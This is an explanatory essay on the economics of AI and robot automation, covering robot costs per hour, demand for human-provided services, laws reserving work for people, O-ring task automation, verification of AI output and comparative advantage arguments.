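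*Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that factory use is growing from this low base. Chinese manufacturers have put humanoids on trial production lines, and the battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug in connectors at human speed with 99% reliability. That would be an important result, because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle. Athletic ability is a poor guide to a robot's usefulness at work. At a robot sports event in August, humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (Nature, 2026).

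### What an hour of robot work costs

To compare a robot with a worker, an employer needs to know what the robot costs for each hour of human work it replaces:

cost per hour = P / (D × h × s)

Here P is the robot's price, D the number of days it lasts, h the hours it works each day and s its speed compared with a person's. Figure's humanoid costs $130,000, and in the parcel demonstration it worked at about a quarter of human speed. If it worked 20 hours a day, as Rivière and Denain suggest a robot could, it would do five hours of human work a day, or 1,825 hours a year, which is slightly less than one full-time job. The lifetimes below are assumptions.

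| Robot lasts | At a quarter of human speed | At human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $71 | $18 |
| 3 years | $24 | $6 |
| 5 years | $14 | $4 |

The slow robot has to last more than three and a half years to pay for itself if it replaces a worker who costs $20 an hour. A robot that worked at human speed would need less than 11 months. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, though the price may include other services. A robot at that price working at a quarter of human speed would cost $33 an hour even if it lasted five years.

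These figures leave out electricity, repairs and supervision. Supervision alone can cancel the saving. Four robots at a quarter of human speed do the work of one person, so if they need a full-time attendant on the same pay, the employer saves nothing even if the robots are free. That makes unattended operation more important than a low price. DYNA Robotics, whose robots fold towels for laundries, has run a robot for 24 hours without human help, but only on napkins.

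Some humanoid robots are already cheap. 1X rents out its Neo for $500 a month, so ten hours of useful work a week would cost about $12 an hour. That would be low enough to compete with a cleaner if Neo could do the cleaning, but when it watered plants in a demonstration, it did not appear to be working autonomously.

### From a prototype to millions of robots

Even after a robot can do a job, companies still have to build and deploy it in large numbers. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra asks whether forecasters should extend the production trend once the robots are good enough, as they can with solar panels. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, ignoring any that wear out. If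 output instead quadrupled every year, which is slightly faster than it grew in the year to mid-2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2032.

The slower of these calculations is close to the bottom of Lee's range, but both count from today. Lee would start counting later, because current humanoids lack the dexterity and durability to qualify as the prototype. Employers may also not need so many humanoids. Lee notes that a simpler, cheaper machine can often do 90% of a task while a person does the rest, and that arrangement could last a long time.

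The delay between automating office work and automating physical work could vary widely. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, by the economist Marc Bara (2025), treats physical work as harder because it needs more compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. In the paper's numerical example, physical work needs 10 million times as much compute as cognitive work, and the supply of compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. But the estimates Bara cites are also consistent with a gap of only 100 times, which would cut the 92 years to about 35. If the gap were 10 million times but the supply doubled every year, automating all physical work would take 27 years. More compute would also solve only part of the problem, because robots' joints would still wear out.

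### Which physical work will last longest?

Varied work spread over many places looks hardest to automate. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them. Each site is different, and someone has to be there for the small part of the job that a robot can't do. Even a capable robot would be expensive to use for such work, because it would spend much of the day travelling or waiting. A $130,000 robot that lasts five years and works at human speed costs about $4 per hour of work if it works 20 hours a day, but about $36 if it works two.

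Delicate work is less certain to stay with humans. Surgeons and mechanics need much more skill than today's robots have, and Brooks may be right that such skill requires a sense of touch. But Physical Intelligence's robots have already done several tasks that Holson chose because they seemed to need touch or better hands. Employers can also change the work to suit the machine. Online retailers, for example, now use soft packages that suction cups can grip easily.

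Jobs where mistakes are serious will probably be automated later than similar jobs where they are minor, because a robot needs a far better record before anyone will trust it to work alone. Cooking is hard to automate partly for this reason, since a burnt meal can't be rescued and a kitchen accident can hurt someone. But the risk of serious mistakes doesn't protect a job permanently. Driving is dangerous, and Narayanan says self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers.

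Plumbers and repair technicians will probably keep their work longer than warehouse pickers or laundry workers, but the dates are very uncertain. Experts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 and thought some would cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson thought in September 2025 that home robots were 15 years away, but the company Physical Intelligence met most of the challenges in his test within about three months.

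## Which work stays human because people want, or the law requires, a person?

A robot with perfect hands and a perfect safety record could replace a plumber, but not a singer whose audience has paid to hear a person sing. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls live music a human-intrinsic good, meaning a good or service that loses value if no person provides it. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls the part of the economy that sells such goods the relational sector. This sector could extend well beyond the arts. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that machines could take over most of a doctor's work, such as filling in insurance forms, and the job would still be relational if patients paid more to hear the diagnosis from a person.

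Customers' tastes are only one reason a job might resist automation:

| Why a person does the work | Examples | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want a person's company or attention | Nannies, hospice carers, clergy | Customers come to accept machines |
| Buyers value a human maker or competitor | Athletes, memoirists, bespoke tailors | Buyers can't tell the difference or stop caring |
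| Law or custom requires a person | Licensed therapists, judges, legislators | A change in law or custom |
| Someone has to find out what people want and instruct the AI | Project managers, designers | Clients instruct the AI themselves |
| The market is too small or the sites too varied for robots to pay | Restorers, specialist repairers, plumbers | Cheap general-purpose robots |

More capable machines would eventually be able to replace project managers and restorers. They might also outperform hospice carers, athletes and judges without replacing them, because people want more than skill from those jobs.

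### Do people buy more human work as they get richer?

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that automation will move workers into the relational sector, where the value of a good or service depends on who provides it, much as it once moved them off farms. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent their extra income on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend more of their money in the relational sector.

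Imas opens with the example of Starbucks. Machines have been able to make its coffee for years, and the company automated more and more of the work to raise its thin margins. Management then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. The chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups with keeping customers in the shops, but also credits ceramic cups and better seats, which need no extra staff.

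Broader evidence comes from economic history. When machines make something cheaper, people buy differently because relative prices have changed and because they have money left over. Economists call the second influence the income effect. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) separates it from the effect of prices using post-war data on 39 countries. Imas cites their estimate that the income effect explains over 75% of past structural change, the movement of work from farming into manufacturing and then services. Their 2020 draft gives over 73%, as a share of the movement in employment their model predicts rather than of all the movement that took place. Another economist, Timo Boppart, had found that supply and demand contributed about equally.

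Even the higher estimate does not show that richer people want human providers. Comin and colleagues mainly divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services, so live concerts and telephone helplines are in the same category. For most of the period they studied, people bought services from other people because no machine could provide those services.

Household spending gives more direct evidence. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. But Hubmer also found that labour's share of American income had fallen as the country got richer, because new technology favoured capital enough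 to outweigh the effect of this spending pattern.

### What is a human maker worth to buyers?

Imas thinks people want some things partly because others want them and can't have them. More wealth doesn't satisfy this desire, because it depends on comparison with others. Imas and Madarász tested the idea in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023). Their 118 participants had each earned $15 and could bid for a T-shirt designed for the experiment. The price was drawn at random, and participants bought the shirt only if they had bid more than that price, so they had good reason to bid what it was worth to them. In some groups, though, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 when some could not.

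In a later experiment, 100 people each made two bids for a print of a painting. One bid would apply if everyone could buy the print, and the other if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median bid was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second. Imas's essay says the median nearly doubled here too, but the increase was 50%. A separate group knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did, and excluding those others did not raise their bids.

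Nobody in these experiments chose between a person and a machine. Imas has since run an experiment with Graelin Mandel that compares the two. People bid for physical art prints after hearing how much AI had been involved and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-made art. Imas thinks this is because people believe AI could always make another one.

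The size of that difference is uncertain. In the interview with Patel, Imas described a comparison between one copy and 500 and said scarcity made no difference to the price of AI-made prints, which doesn't match the 21% in the essay. Other research finds that people's opinions of AI art don't always affect what they pay. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and told them either a person or AI had written it. Readers rated the story lower when told it was AI's, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. This is a reason to discount surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

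Buyers also have to know whether a person made the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses a test in which 11,123 people guessed whether pictures were human-made or AI-made and named a favourite. They tended to choose a picture they believed a person had made, yet the two most popular pictures were AI-made. Human artists therefore need buyers to trust their labels. With that trust, competition from AI may even help them. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people valued art labelled as human-made more highly when they compared it with AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI.

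Outside the arts, people probably prefer human workers partly because they doubt that AI will do the job well. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants trusted human workers (3.41 on average) and teams of humans and AI (3.43) more than AI agents alone (3.02). Those who trusted AI more also wanted it to do more of the work. If trust in AI grows as it improves, some of the demand for human workers will disappear.

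Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate such doubts from objections of principle. They asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. With today's AI, respondents accepted automation in about 30% of occupations, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. The figure rose to 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person. The Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) attributes the resistance to worries about feasibility rather than ethics. Such worries don't easily explain the remaining 42% of occupations, unless respondents did not really believe in the better AI they imagined.

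Some people clearly oppose AI for reasons other than its performance. A majority of AI's American opponents said their views would not change even if it proved safe and beneficial, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). No survey can settle what they would do if the human version cost ten times as much.

### A model in which human work takes nearly all spending

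In most economic models of automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can do everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows how even a mild taste for human work could reverse this. In its simplest model, people get satisfaction, or utility, from the goods that machines provide, K, and from the work that people provide, L:

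u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

However large K becomes, machine goods can never contribute more than 10 to the total. Human work can never contribute more than 1, so people could live well without it. They will still pay for it if an extra unit brings them enough extra satisfaction. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to that extra satisfaction, which is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for human work. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives labour's share of spending:

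labour's share = L e^−L / (L e^−L + 10K e^−K)

Owners can build more machines, but each person can do only so much work, so this example holds L at 1. Labour's share of spending is then about 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, even though human work has not improved. Machine goods have become ten times as plentiful, but the price of each unit has fallen by about 99.99% relative to that of human work.

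Human work is also a luxury in this model, meaning that richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on it. When K is 5 and nearly everyone has the same budget, a person with less than 38% of that budget buys only machine goods. The average person spends about half of their budget on human work, and an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths. Standard models don't show this pattern because they usually have rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way.

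### Why the money might go elsewhere

Trammell doesn't expect the model's result to hold in practice, because human work isn't the only thing that will stay scarce. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and patented products could also take a growing share of spending. Neither these nor human performance dominates the economy today. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.

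Some wants may never be satisfied. A philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would value the millionth unit of capital as much as the first, whereas someone with a warehouse full of luxury cars would get almost nothing from one more. Spending to beat a rival can also stay valuable at any level. A country at war wants a stronger army than its enemy's, so even after both sides double their forces, each still has reason to add more. Rich people could similarly compete for status by owning more companies than their rivals, without hiring anyone.

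Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell shows how this could matter with another formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of their time that people spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of what machines offer instead. Once N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, every hour with a human provider makes the customer worse off, even if the provider charges nothing. Many people already prefer Waymo's driverless taxis to an Uber with a driver. The argument is weaker for patients who spend all day in a hospital bed, because they give up little else to have company.

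Trammell's most important objection is that companies will invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of it, because people can now buy cars and smartphones. To allow for this, Trammell replaces the fixed limit of 10 with N, which now rises as new goods appear:

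u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

In the table below, N and K both start at 10 and L stays at 1. If N never changes, this model is the same as the first, except that machine goods are measured in smaller units.

| Machine goods, compared with the start | Labour's share with no new goods | Labour's share if N grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 9% | 9% |
| 5 times | 52% | 2% |
| 10 times | 99% | 1% |

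The result therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly inventors find new uses for machines, and AI could do much of the inventing. Trammell compares human work to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because other firms kept inventing new drinks. Trammell concedes that human work may not follow the same pattern. Spectators still spend more to watch people play chess than to watch machines, even though the machines play better.

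Imas expects spending and jobs to move into the relational sector, but accepts that labour's share of total income may fall, though not to zero. Both economists could be right if the relational sector employs more people while machine production grows faster. In the earlier worked example, the hairdressers, musicians and waiters earned more while their share of income fell.

Imas and Trammell do disagree about what the spending of today's rich people implies for everyone else. Imas points out that billionaires still buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, so other people might do the same if they became that rich. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replies that rich people have probably bought more human services than poor people since the Dark Ages, and incomes have since grown hundreds of times over, yet the share spent on human performers is still close to zero. Imas answers that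 factory goods replaced artisans' work when most households were poor and needed the cheaper version, and that demand for artisans' work could return once the basics cost almost nothing.

Trammell makes the stronger argument about labour's share, because comparing rich and poor households in the same year leaves out everything that companies have yet to invent. That doesn't refute Imas's prediction about where people will work. Performers are also a narrow test of that prediction, because teaching and nursing have employed far more people.

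### Work reserved by law and custom

Lawmakers can keep a job human even when customers would accept a machine. In August 2025, Illinois restricted therapy to licensed professionals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, interact directly with patients or produce a treatment plan without a clinician's review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight*. Nevada had already banned AI applications that administer psychotherapy.

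Customers' preferences alone might not have kept therapy a human job. The law firm Taft cites an April 2025 Harvard Business Review study that found therapy and companionship to be the most common use of generative AI. Illinois passed its law partly out of concern for patients, but an official statement in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) also mentions protecting the jobs of the state's "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

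Laws like this also make someone answerable. Illinois therapists may use AI for support, such as appointment reminders, but must take full responsibility for it. A licensing board can suspend a therapist who harms a patient, but it has no similar power over a program. Lawmakers could instead make the company that sells the program pay for any harm, so the need for accountability doesn't prove that only a person could do the work.

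How much work such a rule preserves depends on what it requires the person to do. A clinician who only has to approve treatment plans might get through dozens of AI-written ones in a day, while one who has to talk to the patient still needs an hour for every hour of therapy. The Illinois law requires both, and most of the jobs it protects come from the requirement to talk to patients.

Judges and elected politicians are human largely because the people who wrote the rules had no need to consider an alternative. The American constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to be citizens aged 25 or over, which implicitly excludes software. These offices are few, and their number doesn't grow with the economy. Congress has 535 voting members however much the country produces. AI could also do most of the work while a human holds the office, for example by drafting a judge's rulings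 or a politician's speeches.

Work that a rule reserves for people lasts only as long as the rule does. Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* says the state's law could test the Trump administration's willingness to stop states from regulating AI. Customers can also find ways around a rule. The blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) notes that the law exempts peer support and religious counselling. A lonely person can also still talk to a general-purpose chatbot.

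How long a rule requiring a human lasts will depend partly on why people support it. Those who want human judges because they think people judge more accurately may change their minds when AI becomes more accurate. That wouldn't give people a reason to change their minds if they believe only a person should send another person to prison. In an abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley similarly distinguish doubts about performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist. But even voters who object on principle may hesitate if human judges become much slower and more expensive than AI.

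### How many people could this work employ?

According to Imas, education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services employ nearly 50 million Americans, or about three in ten workers. That figure includes staff whom customers never meet. Human work could remain widespread if customers insist on people throughout these sectors. But if customers wanted a person for only a quarter of the hours, the same services would need about 12.5 million full-time workers, and demand would have to quadruple to keep all 50 million employed.

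Nobody knows the real fraction. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data and would need to ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person in each task. AI exposure scores can't replace that data. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that workers more often associate low-exposure tasks with in-person contact and building relationships, but a low score may reflect only AI's current limits.

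Imas's own experiments also fit the arts better than care. They show that people pay more for a print when it is unique, but exclusivity doesn't make a good nurse more valuable. The case for human nurses and teachers rests on people wanting attention and understanding from another person, which the T-shirt and print experiments did not measure.

Customers' time also limits how much one-to-one service work there can be. If everyone spent 40 hours a week providing these services, everyone would also have to spend an average of 40 hours a week receiving them. Some human work takes less of the customer's time. For example, a tailor can spend days on a suit and need the customer for only an hour's fitting. Childcare and care for frail people also fit more easily into the day, because the people receiving care need someone there anyway.

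Pay would depend on how many people looked for this work after losing other jobs. In Trammell's first formula, tripling the supply of human work from 1 to 3 cuts its price relative to machine goods by 86%, and total spending on it falls too. Carers might still be able to buy more than they can today if machine goods became cheap enough. Training and licensing rules could keep pay up by limiting new entrants, but then fewer of the people who had lost their jobs would find work.

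A market with a few stars would employ far fewer people, because a singer can reach millions through recordings, while a carer can look after only a few people at once. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could be the only reason labour's share of income stays above zero, while everyone else's wages shrink towards nothing as a share of GDP. Live performance spreads the money more widely, but the economist Pascual Restrepo classes it as supplementary work, meaning the economy can keep growing without any increase in it. Even well-paid performers may therefore have little leverage.

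Care is therefore the more likely source of mass employment, at least in rich countries. Imas is more worried about developing countries that have relied on exporting goods to richer ones. Their workers could lose those jobs to machines before enough local customers can afford human care.

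## Do the last human tasks become more valuable as the rest are automated?

Few customers care who reviews a contract or checks an invoice. In jobs like these, people will keep only the tasks that machines do badly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said optimistically in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when that last tenth grows into a better job and when employers need fewer people.

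Suppose a law firm's lawyers spend 90% of their time reviewing documents and 10% on strategy. Once AI reviews the documents, they all keep their jobs only if strategy work grows tenfold. That growth could come from giving each client more attention and from attracting new clients with lower prices.

### When one weak task spoils the whole

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which the qualities of tasks multiply instead of adding up. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product takes ten steps and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of the products work. If that rate falls to 90%, only about 35% do.

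Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who has a fixed number of hours to divide among tasks. They reach three results:

- Automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the others, so judging tasks one at a time is misleading.
- Firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve gradually.
- Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

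A small example shows where the gain comes from. A worker spreads ten hours evenly over ten tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. Every task therefore has quality *a*, and output is a^10. Machines of quality *q* then take over five tasks. The worker can now spend two hours on each of the other five, which raises their quality to 2a. Output becomes q^5 × (2a)^5, and dividing by the original a^10 gives the change:

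new output / old output = (2q/a)^5

| Machine quality, compared with the worker's at the start | Output, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 times |
| 50% | No change |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 32 times |

Automation is profitable once *q* exceeds half of *a*, if we ignore the cost of the machines. The machines can be much worse than the worker at the automated tasks and still be worth using, because the worker then does the remaining tasks better.

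The size of the gain depends on assuming that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If it raised quality by only 20%, the machines would need to be at least 83% as good as the worker, and equally good machines would multiply output by 2.5 instead of 32. Lawyers probably think better about strategy with more time, but a second hour spent checking an invoice adds little.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. Their theoretical result shows that workers' income can rise, but not how often it does. Imas expects pay to rise in most cases where the worker becomes more productive.

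### Why firms automate tasks in batches

In the same example, if the original output is 1 and the machines are as good as the worker was at the start, one machine raises output to 2.6 and six raise it to 39. If each machine costs 6.4 to rent, the firm does best to rent none. At 6.3, it does best to install six at once, although one alone would lose money. A small fall in price can therefore lead a firm to automate most of a job at once.

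Two other studies predict sudden changes, for different reasons. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, assumes that doing one task makes people better at related ones. It predicts little effect on output when machines can do only a few of the related tasks, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. The predicted gain is larger when the remaining related tasks are automated.

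Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study jobs made up of steps in a fixed order. They show that a firm may give AI a step that people do better because it is part of a chain that AI can run from start to finish. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. People may therefore lose a task even if they do it better than AI, especially if it falls between two automated ones.

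### Which tasks disappear

A valuable remaining task may still pay poorly if almost anyone could do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes the simple parts of a job or the parts that take training. They assume a worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies.

Their main example compares two American occupations that computers changed after 1980. Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation.

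| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks' hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks' hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Software automated accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with problems that needed specialised knowledge. Fewer people qualified, and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, software and scanners automated the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving mostly counting and stocking. More people could do the job, so employment grew and pay fell. Assuming hours per worker stayed the same, the total earnings of accounting clerks had fallen by about 5% by 2018, while those of inventory clerks had more than doubled.

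Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in task descriptions, treating rare, specialised words as a sign of expert work. When the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, a large change, pay rose by 18%. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks' employment may also have fallen because each clerk became more productive and employers didn't need much more accounting.

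The same task can be the simple part of one job and the expert part of another. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson expect AI that writes code to raise the pay of senior software engineers, who can leave routine programming to it and concentrate on design. Junior engineers were hired to do that work, so their pay should fall, though more people might enter the field. So far, young workers' employment has fallen in occupations highly exposed to AI, which doesn't fit the prediction about more people entering.

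Gans (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*: employers can redraw jobs after automation, and may keep the senior job while eliminating the junior one that included the automated task. The junior job then doesn't become easier to enter, because it no longer exists.

### Is checking AI's work the last human task?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification, or checking whether AI's work is any good, will become the main limit on economic growth. More compute keeps making AI's work cheaper, but people can't check it much faster than before. Suppose one analyst takes ten hours to write a report and another takes an hour to check it. If AI writes the reports for almost nothing, the same people can turn out eleven times as many by spending all their time on checking. Faster AI wouldn't raise output any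 further, because each report would still take a person an hour to check.

Catalini and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of checking:

cost of checking = w × t / S

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes to learn whether the work was good, and *S* is the checker's experience. A short piece of code is cheap to check because it soon works or fails, while a corporate strategy may take years to fail.

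However scarce checkers are, a firm will pay them to check AI's work only if mistakes would cost it more than the checking. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect experts to find this work mainly in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence. Where the harm falls on other people or appears much later, firms may use AI's work unchecked. AI also takes over the junior work through which people used to become experts. That makes experienced checkers scarcer, but their corrections can become training data for a system that replaces them.

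People can be left with more checking than AI's success rate suggests, because the cases it can't handle are often the hardest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes this point about automated reviews within organisations. If AI handles 90% of cases but the other 10% used to take half the staff's time, it saves at most half the labour.

The obvious reply is that AI can check AI's work. This already works well in mathematics, where a proof-checking program can test every step of a proof written in its language, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Catalini and colleagues accept that proofs are easy to check, and AI agents can now do much of the work of translating proofs into that kind of language, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. A person should still confirm that the program has checked the theorem mathematicians had in mind, but a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than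 its proof.

No such program exists for a legal brief or a bathroom design. An AI checker has to use judgement, and it may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. Suppose AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of reports and a separate AI misses 10% of those mistakes. An undetected mistake would remain in 1% of reports. If the checker has the same blind spots and misses 80% of the mistakes, that rises to 8%. The automated judge that overrated GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index made a similar error.

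The blind spots that AI checkers share with the systems they check are a good reason to keep human checkers for now, but a weak reason to expect the work to last. In the model from Catalini and colleagues, the cost of AI checking falls as compute grows, so people keep the work only while AI checkers are less trustworthy than they are. Developers can try to close that gap, for example by training the checker separately or testing it on mistakes that people have already found. Human checkers will probably last longest where results take years to appear, because developers will also have to wait years to learn whether their AI checker was right.

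### When machines can do the last task too

All these gains depend on people still being better than machines at something. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess, teams of a person and a computer were briefly stronger than either alone. Computers then improved so much that the human partner no longer helped.

The O-ring example shows how abruptly this could happen. Suppose machines do nine of the ten tasks and the worker spends all ten hours on the last one, reaching a quality of 10*a*. A machine would do that task at quality *q*. The worker adds *q*^9 × (10*a* − *q*) to output, which is the most the firm would pay to keep them if machines cost nothing.

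| Machine quality | What the worker adds, compared with its peak |
|---|---|
| 5a | 3% |
| 7a | 31% |
| 9a | 100% |
| 9.5a | 81% |
| 10a | 0% |

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and machines do nine of them. As the machines improve at those nine, doing the tenth well becomes more valuable. Once they can almost match the worker on the tenth, the value of the worker's labor quickly falls to nothing. The exact figures depend on the example, but rising pay in a mostly automated job is poor evidence that the job is safe.

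As with truck driving, firms also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than an earlier one, because they save the entire wage only when no tasks are left for the worker. A reader commenting on Imas's essay about jobs warned white-collar workers that they could become steadily more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". Gans is less certain about pay before that point, because the worker contributes more while the firm gets closer to managing without them.

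It can be hard to tell when machines have reached the last task. In a June 2025 comment reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Narayanan pointed out that radiologists' employment was growing even though nobody had identified a task at which they beat AI. Narayanan suspects that jobs contain more than any list of tasks captures, and that people overlook this mainly in jobs they don't know well. Radiologists may still be doing something essential that nobody has written down. Or hospitals may just be slow to change. Employment figures can't show which explanation is right.

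The same limit applies to the whole economy. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks can't easily replace one another. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%, because the other tasks would still limit output. If some tasks always needed people, labour's share of income in this model would eventually approach 100%.

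That result reverses if machines can do every task. In Autor's formulas, the value of an extra hour of work rises in proportion to output as long as production needs people. Once production no longer needs people, an hour of work is worth only the compute it saves, and that amount stays the same however much the economy grows.

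## If machines can do everything, does comparative advantage keep people in work?

A less capable producer can keep work that a more capable one would do better, as long as the more capable one has something more valuable to do. David Ricardo made this principle, called comparative advantage, famous in 1817 by using it to explain why countries trade. Some economists now use it to argue that people could still have jobs even if AI outperformed them at everything.

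In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Hendrickson (2026) illustrates comparative advantage with two growers. In a season, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, while Adam, who has better technology, can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. Adam is better at growing both, but he gives up four carrots for each banana he grows. Betty gives up only two, so she has a comparative advantage in bananas.

Suppose each of them would otherwise split the season evenly between the crops, and they agree to trade at three carrots for a banana:

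| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Betty | 5 carrots, 2.5 bananas | 7.5 carrots, 2.5 bananas |
| Adam | 40 carrots, 10 bananas | 42.5 carrots, 10 bananas |

Betty grows only bananas and sells half of them, 2.5, to Adam. He grows the other 7.5 himself and uses the time saved to grow carrots. Each ends up with 2.5 more carrots.

Comparative advantage depends only on the ratio between the crops each person can grow. If Betty could grow only a tenth of a carrot or a twentieth of a banana in a season, a banana would still cost Betty two carrots and Adam four. Both would still gain from trading, but Betty couldn't live on the proceeds. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade can benefit both sides, but it puts no lower limit on wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that no economic law ensures as many jobs as there are people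 who want them.

### The argument from limited compute

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. He argues that AI needs compute, which will always be limited, so its owners will use it where it earns the most. People don't need compute to work, so they can do the rest.

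In Smith's example, an hour with an AI doctor uses one gigaflop of compute and is worth $1,000, while an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. The same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

The doctor's pay depends on what the compute is worth elsewhere. Suppose companies build more compute and its price falls to $900. A patient who buys the AI appointment is then $100 better off, so the human doctor can charge no more than $100 for an appointment worth $200. If the price falls to $800, the human doctor would have to work for nothing.

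*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives a rule for when a firm will use AI instead of a worker, which also includes the cost of checking AI's work. If a worker costs $30 an hour and AI's work on an hour-long task takes six minutes to check, using AI saves the firm money only when the compute costs less than $27. If the price of compute then doubles, every such task that had needed more than $13.50 of compute goes back to people.

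Smith thinks compute can never become too cheap for this argument to work. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, which keeps raising the value of its best uses. But the price of compute depends on the least valuable use that its owners still find worthwhile, not on the best one. If they build computers faster than anyone invents valuable new uses for them, the price can fall even as total output rises sharply.

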